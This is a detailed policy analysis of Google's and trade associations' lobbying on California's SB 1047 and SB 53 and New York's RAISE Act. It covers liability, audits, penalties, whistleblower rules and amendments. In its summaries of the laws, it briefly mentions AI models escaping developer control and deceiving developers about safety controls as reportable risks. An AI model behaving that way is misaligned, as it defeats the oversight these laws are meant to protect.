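The coalition preferred federal rules from early on. In March, CalChamber (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that a state law would add confusion. The coalition's May letter, which SIIA (2024) published, says much the same. Wiener agreed that a uniform federal law would be ideal. But he said in June that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s, apart from the ban on TikTok, and that the House majority leader had just said he expected no significant AI legislation. After the bill passed, Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill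 passes California Legislature* (2024). One set of national rules would have been easier for companies to follow, but none was on offer in 2024, so waiting for Congress meant relying on voluntary commitments for an unknown number of years.

The coalition had a stronger argument about liability for other people's modifications. Anyone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it, and a few fine-tuning services let customers do so without the weights. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model unless the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations (30% of the minimum for a covered model), in which case responsibility passed to the person who modified it.

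The committee's staff doubted that this rule was workable. They compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested training on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), with OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could alter a model using one 65-millionth as much data as its original training, and the first developer would still be responsible for the result. The leaked figures may be wrong, but only a huge error would make the rule acceptable for a developer. The committee let the new state office adjust the threshold from 2027 but otherwise left the problem unresolved.

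Wiener replied that developers already faced a wider risk under ordinary negligence law, because anyone can sue over a harm of any size, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. The comparison is fair, but the bill would have added a new liability to the existing one. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether it would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said no.

He also understated the new liability. He told the committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. According to the staff's summary, the bill also allowed court action over an imminent threat to public safety. It also banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model even if the developer had tested it, so a company that misjudged its test results could have broken the law.

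Open models made the liability problem worse, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't see who is using them or take them back. CalChamber argued that developers would stop publishing models if they were responsible for every later use, and that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's machines. The committee fixed the shutdown problem by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls, but it did much less about responsibility for later use.

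This mattered less to Google than to Meta, which had built its AI strategy on giving away its Llama models. Google has released important open software, including its 2018 language model BERT, but it kept the weights of its leading Gemini models private. Chamber of Progress (2024) warned in April that the bill would freeze innovation in models, and it told the privacy committee in June that the bill would entrench "the largest incumbent players", which include Google. If the Chamber was right, the bill would have protected Google, one of its funders, from competition, and the Chamber was arguing against Google's commercial interest. Google more likely expected the bill's costs to outweigh any such benefit.

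The coalition didn't soften its position much after Wiener's August amendments. In a notice to Assembly members on 23 August, published by CCIA (2024), it still opposed the bill and said the effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". On 6 September CalChamber asked Newsom for a veto, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability", kill switches and intrusive checks on cloud customers. Some of this was out of date or exaggerated. The bill never required a guarantee, even in June, and by September it required only reasonable care. Wiener had also refused to include strict liability, which would have made developers pay even if they had acted reasonably. The bill did require checks on cloud customers, and Google, as a cloud provider, had more reason to object to them than most of the coalition's members.

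### A promise and a legal duty

Wiener's main criticism of the large companies was that they were fighting a bill that required safety testing after promising to do such testing at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul in May 2024. At the June hearing, Kagan named Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies that had promised in Seoul "to take similar action". In August, a CalMatters (2024) opinion piece accused Google and Meta of lobbying against their own commitments.

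Wiener saw the White House commitments as evidence that companies could comply with the bill. The associations' coalition cited the same commitments in its August notice as part of its case for a national approach, arguing that California didn't need the bill.

Wiener was right about the testing. A company that had publicly agreed to test its models for catastrophic risks could hardly call such tests impossible. But his summary left out much of the bill, and he did not claim that the companies had already promised all of it. Google writes, interprets and can revise its own framework, whereas the June text required a protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior executive would also have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill required outside audits and checks on cloud customers, and it gave a court power over the model if things went wrong.

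He thought that the industry's objection "really boils down to the liability piece", and Daylami's testimony supports him. She told the committee that the liability provisions could not be separated from the rest of the bill, and that together they turned "a simple assessment" into regulation of the technology itself. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech."

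A legal duty differs from a voluntary promise, and a company could object to the duty in good faith. Suppose Google tested a model carefully and released it, and someone then used it in an attack that killed many people. Under a voluntary promise, Google would have to explain itself to the public. Under SB 1047, it might also have to persuade a court that its tests had been good enough, and in 2024 there was no settled standard for judging them. Fear of that could make a careful company slower to release useful models.

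But the possibility of being held to account would also have given others a reason to trust the promise. Wiener told the committee that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure they would be under to make a profit. A voluntary commitment offers no protection if either changes. The industry's reply therefore explains why Google could support testing and oppose the bill, but it also implies that the public should not rely too much on the promises.

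### The appeal to Newsom

Some current or former Google staff disagreed with the company. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, according to another edition of the encyclopedia article. That total doesn't show how many signers came from Google DeepMind or how many still worked there. The letter is evidence of dissent among people who knew the technology well, but not of what most of their colleagues thought. Among prominent former Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

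Newsom's reasons for the veto partly match Google's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the bill might curtail innovation and pointed to more than a dozen other bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. That is close to Friend's complaint. He also began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Encina Advisors had used the same figure a month earlier. It came from a Forbes list of promising *privately held* AI companies, which would exclude Google because its parent is publicly traded. Newsom's version didn't mention that the companies were privately held. His office could have taken the number from CalChamber's website, Forbes or somewhere else, so his use of it isn't good evidence of lobbying.

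Newsom's central argument was that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Neither press account of Google's letter mentions this argument, and it would be a strange one for Google to make, since it supports regulating more models. The argument has some merit, because although the state could have changed the computing threshold after 2026, under the June text only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. But the bill's failure to cover small models was a weak reason to leave large ones uncovered.

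Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. CalChamber had told the privacy committee in June that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", so his objection was closer to the coalition's than to any position Google is known to have taken. The argument works poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single setting. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could ask the same chatbot that other people use for homework.

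Newsom rejected other parts of the industry's case. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, which was the opposite of the coalition's position. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and he wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. He didn't mention liability for modified models, which was probably the coalition's best argument. His veto message was a public justification, so it may have left out some of his reasons.

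After the veto, Google thanked Newsom for "helping California continue to lead", again emphasizing the state's standing in AI. Newsom had blocked the bill Google opposed, but he had also promised to work with the legislature on another one.

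## What did Google do about SB 53?

Google has no known public position on SB 53. It was missing from the Assembly privacy committee's list of positions in both July and September 2025. But six associations that Google helps fund did register a position, and the final law includes several changes they had asked for.

### From the working group to the law

After his veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names the group's leaders as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June.

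The report didn't endorse any bill. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they assess and reduce their models' risks and outsiders can check. It also recommended incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. Liability had been the industry's main objection to SB 1047, so a bill that followed the report would probably be easier for Google to accept.

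The working group quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a summary that a developer publishes with a model), in which Google wrote that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought a revision within the next few months might give significant help with high-impact attacks. In its July analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this voluntary disclosure to argue that developers should have to publish such thresholds and say when a model reaches them.

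It is unclear whether Google commented on the March draft, or what it asked for if it did. The final report says some commenters doubted whether outside evaluation of AI models was mature enough to rely on, because it lacked standards and evaluators had trouble getting access to the models. The passage the committee quotes doesn't name these commenters.

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. After the final report, Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The table lists the main duties in the law Newsom signed, based on the committee's September analysis and the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

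| Duty | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when releasing it; large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part |
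| Incident reports | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal use | Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally |
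| Whistleblowers | Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation; large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

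Google already published a safety framework and model cards, so the main change was that failing to follow the framework could now cost it up to $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for Google. Lawsuits could cost it more because, as Transformer notes, a court might use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care. But the law itself creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

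### Google's silence

A brief web search in October 2026 found no statement by Google about SB 53, either before or after Newsom signed it, but Google may still have commented on the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes a legislative committee's file on the bill that held correspondence from dozens of organizations and companies, which could include a letter from Google. Google could also have testified at a hearing without registering a position.

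Google does not appear to have publicly supported SB 53 while it was before the legislature. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) called it the first large AI company to do so. San Francisco Public Press later described Anthropic as the only major AI company to have publicly supported the bill. This is true only of the period before the signing, because Meta praised the law afterward.

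There is also no good evidence that Google opposed the bill. Some aggregator websites claim that Alphabet lobbied against it, but neither the committee's two analyses nor the Public Press's reporting supports this.

Google may have objected to SB 53 privately. That would fit its usual practice in Sacramento, but doesn't show that it did so. Transformer heard that critics were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion pieces. They reportedly complained about needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The opponents Transformer names are investors and trade groups, not Google.

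Google may have stayed silent because the trade associations were getting results, unlike in 2024, so it had less reason to criticize a safety bill under its own name. This is a guess, and Google may simply have found the bill acceptable.

### What the associations asked for

In July, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association took the position "oppose unless amended". By September, the opponents also included the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), BSA and a Los Angeles business federation. The opposition grew while the bill was getting weaker, but CTA and BSA wrote their letters in August, when the bill still required outside audits, and they may not have updated their positions after that requirement was removed.

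The two analyses don't give the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's reasons. In a July letter to the committee, Chamber of Progress said that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague and that companies would have to plan for speculative misuse. It also said that transparency reports could reveal business secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The letter criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the text before the committee. CTA made a similar mistake a month later.

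CalChamber's coalition was more careful and more willing to compromise. In its July letter, it said it expected amendments could resolve its concerns and welcomed the bill's focus on transparency. Its first request was to regulate models according to their risk, regardless of the developer's size. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The working group had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on a company's size, so the coalition had a strong argument here.

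In July the committee instead added a revenue threshold of $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. Google's revenue is far above both figures, so the increase didn't directly affect it. The coalition's approach would have put more of Google's smaller competitors under the same rules. Google may have liked that, but in its July letter the coalition also mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against granting competitive advantages. The coalition's members evidently disagreed about parts of the bill, which is another reason not to treat the letter as Google's opinion.

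On several less prominent points the coalition got roughly what it wanted:

- It objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. The final law gives the Department of Technology the job of recommending changes, and the legislature decides.
- It asked for an intent requirement in the ban on false statements. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.
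- It complained that "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" overlapped. Wiener merged them, and he also limited catastrophic risk to a single incident, dropping the words "scheme, or course of conduct" that the coalition had criticized.
- It wanted the definition to leave out publicly available information, federal activities and harms to which a model had not materially contributed. The law has exemptions for all of these, with some conditions.
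- It asked that companies be able to use their existing model cards as transparency reports, which the law allows.

Given so many matches, this partly Google-funded coalition very likely influenced the text. But the letter doesn't show which member wanted which change.

The coalition also lost some arguments. It asked in both July and September for a 60-day period to correct violations, but never got one. It also didn't get a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. It argued that existing whistleblower law was sufficient, but the bill kept its separate whistleblower chapter for AI companies.

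### The late amendments

On 16 July Wiener agreed to committee amendments that made the bill stricter by adding outside audits and a maximum penalty of $10 million. By early September the bill had become weaker and the audits were gone. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a 2 September text that contained the $500 million threshold. More changes followed on 5 September, and the committee compared the result with the version it had passed in July.

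| Subject | After the July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors working on catastrophic risk | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted |
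| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |

No letter or news report ties Google itself to any of these changes. The associations' letters are evidence of industry influence on some of them, but other people also helped shape the text. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). So a change that suited industry could have come from the governor's staff, whether or not a company encouraged it.

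The audit requirement is the clearest case of a Google-funded association opposing a provision that was then dropped. On 12 August the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills unless they were changed. It said the audits would make compliance unworkable and drive innovation out of California, and that enacting any of the five bills would probably lower the state's place in the association's ranking of states for innovation.

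The audits would have been limited to checking whether a company was following its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. No company would have needed one until 2030. That delay was meant to address the objection that there were too few qualified auditors, which was reasonable in 2025. Dropping the audits also removed much of the "verify" from the working group's principle, since the state now has to rely largely on company reports and whistleblowers.

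The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was a limited concession, because the July amendments had reserved the $10 million maximum for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first such violation was $1 million. A company that unknowingly made a harmless mistake, such as publishing a report late, faced a penalty of at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct its first one without paying anything.

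The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on how serious the violation was. This lowered the maximum for the worst offenders, but raised it a hundredfold for minor mistakes and removed the 30-day grace period. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. In July they had asked for enforcement to concentrate on material failures, but their letter, written before the committee had settled on any amounts, didn't propose a maximum. It is therefore unclear whether they asked for the cut.

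In July, the coalition asked that the bill not define contractors as employees, because it feared this would confuse their legal status elsewhere. It suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups and could have kept contractors protected. The September text went further than the coalition's letter by dropping contractors altogether.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either, and that frontier AI companies often use them for red-teaming (trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses). A contractor who red-teamed a Gemini model for Google would have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a problem to the state. It is unclear who wanted the broader exclusion. At an event in November 2025, Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute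 changes to the whistleblower provisions, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it. The July text required large developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The final law requires them only to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

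CalChamber's coalition had asked for less detailed disclosures and more room to redact them, and Chamber of Progress had made similar complaints about transparency reports. Neither letter singled out internal use in the passages the committee quotes. In September the coalition still objected to sending the state a summary every three months. It called this unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information. The security worry was fair, but the coalition's letter didn't mention that the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

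In the letters quoted in the two analyses, no association asked legislators to stop cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and neither did CTA or BSA in August. CTA did complain about a patchwork of state laws, so it would presumably have disliked a patchwork of city laws even more. There is no other evidence of who wanted this change.

**Incidents.** Under the July text, any unauthorized access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident, and developers also had to report when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for danger. The September text removed the threshold reports and made the theft of weights reportable only if it caused death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased Gemini model, Google would not have to report it as a theft under SB 53 unless it led to physical harm. The only incident developers must still report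 before any harm occurs is a model deceiving them about safety controls outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

CalChamber's coalition had made a general request for a narrower definition, asking Wiener to remove "vague triggers" for incident reports. It was especially worried about incidents involving models that other companies had modified. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), which Google does not belong to, made the objection closest to the change on theft. It complained that even an employee's accidental and harmless access to model weights would be reportable.

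## What did Google do about the RAISE Act before the governor signed it?

Google made no known public statement about the RAISE Act between Alex Bores's first draft in August 2024 and Governor Hochul's signature in December 2025. It almost certainly saw the bill early, and its parent company spent money lobbying on similar bills, but there is no record of what it asked for. Five trade associations that Google helps fund did criticize or oppose the bill in writing.

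### The drafts Bores sent out

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores described how he wrote the bill. He finished a first draft in August 2024 and sent it "to all of the major developers", who returned it with edits marked on the text. He sent out a second version in December and got more edits. He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

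Bores's first draft of the RAISE Act predates Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but he used criticism of that bill to revise his own. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the draft before he published it. He had left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and new state regulator, and no opposition had formed yet.

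Bores's phrase "all of the major developers" presumably includes Google, but he hasn't said publicly which companies replied. He told Transformer only that some groups had engaged with the substance, and when he criticized those that hadn't, he was talking about venture capital firms. It's therefore unclear whether Google sent him detailed edits or didn't respond.

Industry as a whole did get changes to the bill. In May 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The RAISE Act*, Bores estimated that he had accepted "probably 90%" of the edits from companies and their associations. He was trying to get the bill passed, so he had a reason to sound accommodating. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the edits were, since refusing to drop the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, for example, could matter more than accepting dozens of changes in wording.

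On 12 May, nine signers sent legislative leaders a joint letter, published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to yearly independent audits and to fines that rose with a developer's spending on computing power. The bill that passed a month later instead capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Transformer's description of it doesn't mention audits. The letter may have contributed to these changes, or Bores may already have heard the same complaints from the companies.

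If Google was one of the companies sending edits, it had less reason to attack the bill in public.

### Google's absence from the public record

The New York State Assembly held a hearing on AI and consumer protection on 20 September 2024, about a month after Bores sent out his first draft. Bores and other members questioned witnesses. A week later, in Capitol Pressroom's *Assembly considers artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he discussed the hearing and the bill he was writing.

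Searches in October 2026 found no testimony or written submission from Google for that hearing, and no Google memo on the RAISE Act. Outside groups did submit their views, including Consumer Reports in *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024). The New York State Senate's official calendar (2024) lists the hearing's subject and chairs but not its witnesses, so it doesn't rule out testimony from Google. Any such testimony would have been given at a hearing on AI in general, before the bill was public.

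Google also didn't respond when a reporter asked for comment after the bill passed, and neither did OpenAI or Meta, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* reported in June 2025 that the three companies had said nothing publicly, though it may have been relying on TechCrunch. The same searches found no later statement by Google to the press and no letter from Google to Hochul.

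### What the associations told legislators and Hochul

The table lists what the Google-funded associations wrote about the bill in 2025.

| Date | Association | Audience | Request or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Chamber of Progress, SIIA, CCIA and NetChoice, with five other signers | Legislative leaders | Reconsider the bill |
| 3 June | CCIA | Assembly leaders | Hold the bill without a vote |
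| June | Chamber of Progress | Hochul | Veto |
| 17 June | NetChoice | Hochul | Veto |
| 17 June | CCIA | Hochul | Veto |
| 18 June | Tech:NYC | Public statement | The bill "misses the mark" |

The signers of the May letter called the bill premature and said it lacked a clear goal. Chamber of Progress later told Hochul there was no "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", according to Transformer.

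The complaint about the goal was wrong, because the bill was meant to prevent critical harms. It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. The complaint about urgency was more reasonable, since Bores had told MIT Technology Review that "we're not talking about any model that exists right now."

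Bores answered that the companies had already agreed to do this work and weren't doing it. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, he said the bill largely copied the White House and Seoul commitments. He complained to Transformer that companies were nevertheless releasing models without public safety information. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he blamed competition. He argued that a company that skips safety steps gets to market first and puts pressure on the rest. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as companies in that race, but not Google. This is a good argument for making the promises binding, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is, which the associations could fairly ask.

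The May signers also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university research project, if these models were so dangerous. But an unjustified exemption would be a reason to remove the exemption rather than drop the bill.

Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. Tech:NYC (2025) warned of heavy compliance burdens, "especially" for startups and smaller companies. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* pointed out at the time that the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. Very few of the more than 2,000 New York AI startups cited in the May letter could have spent anything close to that.

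The bill might have applied to a few well-funded startups. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without yet earning revenue. Such a company is very different from the small local businesses the associations described. Jack Clark of Anthropic also raised the risk to smaller companies, but Gounardes told TechCrunch that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to them.

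Startups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build products on other companies' models. If Google had kept Gemini out of New York to avoid the law, its customers there would have lost access. Google isn't known to have threatened this, and leaving the state with the third-largest economy would have been expensive, though critics often predicted such withdrawals. The associations' emphasis on startups also drew attention away from the few very large companies the bill did cover, including one of the associations' own funders.

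In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote for NetChoice that a web of state laws would create "an untenable compliance nightmare". No such web existed for frontier models when he sent the letter. A month earlier, Bores had said on the podcast that there was nothing to conflict with because no state had passed anything yet. Bores was also in a group chat with legislators from about six states who were working on similar bills.

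But Bores conceded that the objection would carry more weight "once one state has passed something". California did so in September. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The two states also used different tests to decide which developers were large enough to cover, and only New York's bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

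These rules differed but didn't contradict each other, so Google could have complied with both by following the stricter rule wherever they differed, though it would have had to duplicate some paperwork. But the associations now had a better argument than in June, by Bores's own standard. He had set a precedent for them when he copied a California law on employees' inventions word for word, and the tech industry supported his bill because the two matched.

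A Tech:NYC representative told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, according to David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect. The group's president, Julie Samuels, argued that matching the two would "help create a de facto national standard", Fox News reported. A Democratic governor could accept this request much more easily than a request for a veto.

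Both sponsors agreed that a federal law would be even better. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said the best version of the law was "one that exists".

Hedger and CCIA (2025) both objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse. Hedger argued that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, and CCIA compared developers to an engine maker blamed for a mechanic's bad modification. Both exaggerated what the bill did. The bill let the attorney general seek penalties from developers that failed in their own duties, such as following a safety protocol. The Decoder reported that it did not hold developers liable for models that were later modified, and Bores said on the podcast that it didn't change liability for harm after a model's release.

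The comparison with cars also weakens the associations' case, because carmakers must install safety equipment. Gounardes (2025) made that comparison in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags.

The associations had a stronger case when they called the bill vague. A developer would have had to decide which protections were "reasonable" and which risks were "unreasonable" for a model with many uses, and the attorney general could have disagreed afterward. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who wasn't arguing for industry, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

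CCIA had a narrower complaint that could have mattered to Google. It said the bill would void contract terms that shifted liability to a model's users. CCIA was mostly worried about open models, whose licenses usually contain such terms, but noted that sellers of closed models also use contracts to divide responsibility with large customers.

### The support for the bill

San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters, 73 of which backed the bill. Those 73 came from AI safety groups, independent experts, startups and some venture capital firms, so neither startups nor investors were united against it.

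The count makes the opposition look smaller than it was. The May letter had nine signers, several of them associations that each represent many companies. Most of the letters to Hochul also came after the legislature had voted. Transformer reported, without naming the pollster, that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. That figure doesn't show how many of those supporters would have cared if Hochul had weakened it.

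The sponsors had a better answer to the claim that the rules were unworkable. In an August press release, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily agreed to follow the European Union's AI Code of Practice. Companies able to follow that code could presumably also write and follow a safety protocol in New York. But a company might accept a voluntary code and still object to a $30 million fine.

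### The pressure on Hochul

The campaign for a veto began within days of the vote on 12 June. The associations sent letters, and Bores claimed that people from Andreessen Horowitz were also calling New York's members of Congress to ask them to speak out against the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that the legislature had rushed it. Transformer, which had first covered the bill in January, thought this was false. The complaint has slightly more merit if it refers to the final text, which the sponsors were still amending three days before the vote.

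The American Innovators Network ran ads and also texted New Yorkers. Gounardes joked to the Public Press that the texts said the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". In November, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named the network and NetChoice among the groups pressing Hochul to reject the bill.

On 9 December, Hochul made a counteroffer that replaced the whole bill with a text nearly identical to SB 53. That week, the super PAC Leading the Future began running ads against Bores in his congressional race. Bores took them as "a message to the governor" that she could be next. The legislators at first refused Hochul's text, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported a stalemate. City & State (2025) later reported a compromise.

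AI companies lobbied for such a result. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had urged major changes and suggested a text closer to SB 53. A few days later, the public broadcaster WSKG (2025) reported that lobbyists for AI companies and the tech sector were making their case to Hochul. Neither outlet named the companies.

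The bill's supporters were no more specific. On 12 December, a group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. The parents blamed "some of the world's largest AI companies" for an aggressive lobbying campaign and cited Transformer's reporting. But Transformer's October article on the fight over the bill names trade associations and the American Innovators Network, and does not name Google or any other AI developer.

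National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports that Tech:NYC urged a veto and says the group "represents Google and Meta", but that doesn't show that Google agreed with the request. Bloomberg Government's finding about Alphabet's spending on bills like the RAISE Act is stronger evidence that Google was involved in the campaign. Given that finding and Axios's report, Google's lobbyists probably discussed the act with officials in Albany, and it is plausible that they asked for something like California's law, but no document or named witness confirms either.

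There is better evidence that Google wanted to stop state AI laws in general. In June 2025, the week after the RAISE Act passed, Transformer cited a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for a federal moratorium on such laws. The House had approved a ten-year moratorium, which could have made the RAISE Act unenforceable, but Congress didn't enact it. Google said nothing in public about the RAISE Act while its lobbyists were reportedly pushing for the moratorium.

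Gounardes made the same connection in December without naming any company. In a post on X quoted by Fox News, he blamed the pressure in New York on the "Big Tech and VC bullies pushing Trump's AI safety ban". That description fits Google if the Financial Times was right, but he could have meant other companies. When he later described the negotiations to the Public Press, he mentioned Andreessen Horowitz and unspecified industry groups.

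Hochul signed the act on 19 December. The same day, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and called aligning the act with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". In June, Tech:NYC had warned that signing the bill would squander New York's position as a leader in AI.

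## What did New York's chapter amendments change, and what did they mean for Google?

New York's chapter amendments replaced most of the RAISE Act with text from SB 53. Google no longer faces a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and its largest possible fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. It also does not have to report most warning signs before anyone gets hurt. But it must register with a new regulator in New York and help pay that regulator's costs.

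### From Hochul's draft to the final law

Hochul's December 2025 draft crossed out the entire bill. *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky's article for Transformer, relied on two anonymous sources who had seen the edits. The draft kept the yearly review of safety frameworks but capped fines at $1 million and dropped the release ban. It also stopped covering models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. One source said this change "let China off the hook". The sponsors had included distillation to reach companies such as DeepSeek.

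These sources plainly disliked the draft, so their account of the mood in Albany is one-sided. They are more reliable on what the draft contained, because reporters who obtained it themselves described the same main changes in an article carried by Route Fifty.

One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this text and vetoing the bill. Large developers already had to follow SB 53 because they did business in California. Copying that law in New York would mostly have let a second attorney general punish them.

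The final deal includes three provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers still have only 72 hours to report an incident, the maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write its own rules. Lapowsky described the draft as SB 53 with minimal changes, so legislators probably won most of these provisions in the days before Hochul signed. She may have wanted the office herself, though, since it belongs to one of her agencies.

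The agreed text went to the legislature as A. 9449 in the Assembly and S. 8828 in the Senate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment to 6 January 2026. BillTrack50 (2026) gives 8 January for the Senate bill, so the two houses probably introduced their versions two days apart.

Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, had told San Francisco Public Press that the legislature would be failing at its job if it hadn't finished by 19 March, when the original act was due to take effect. The legislature finished on 11 March, but Hochul didn't sign until 27 March.

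### The three texts

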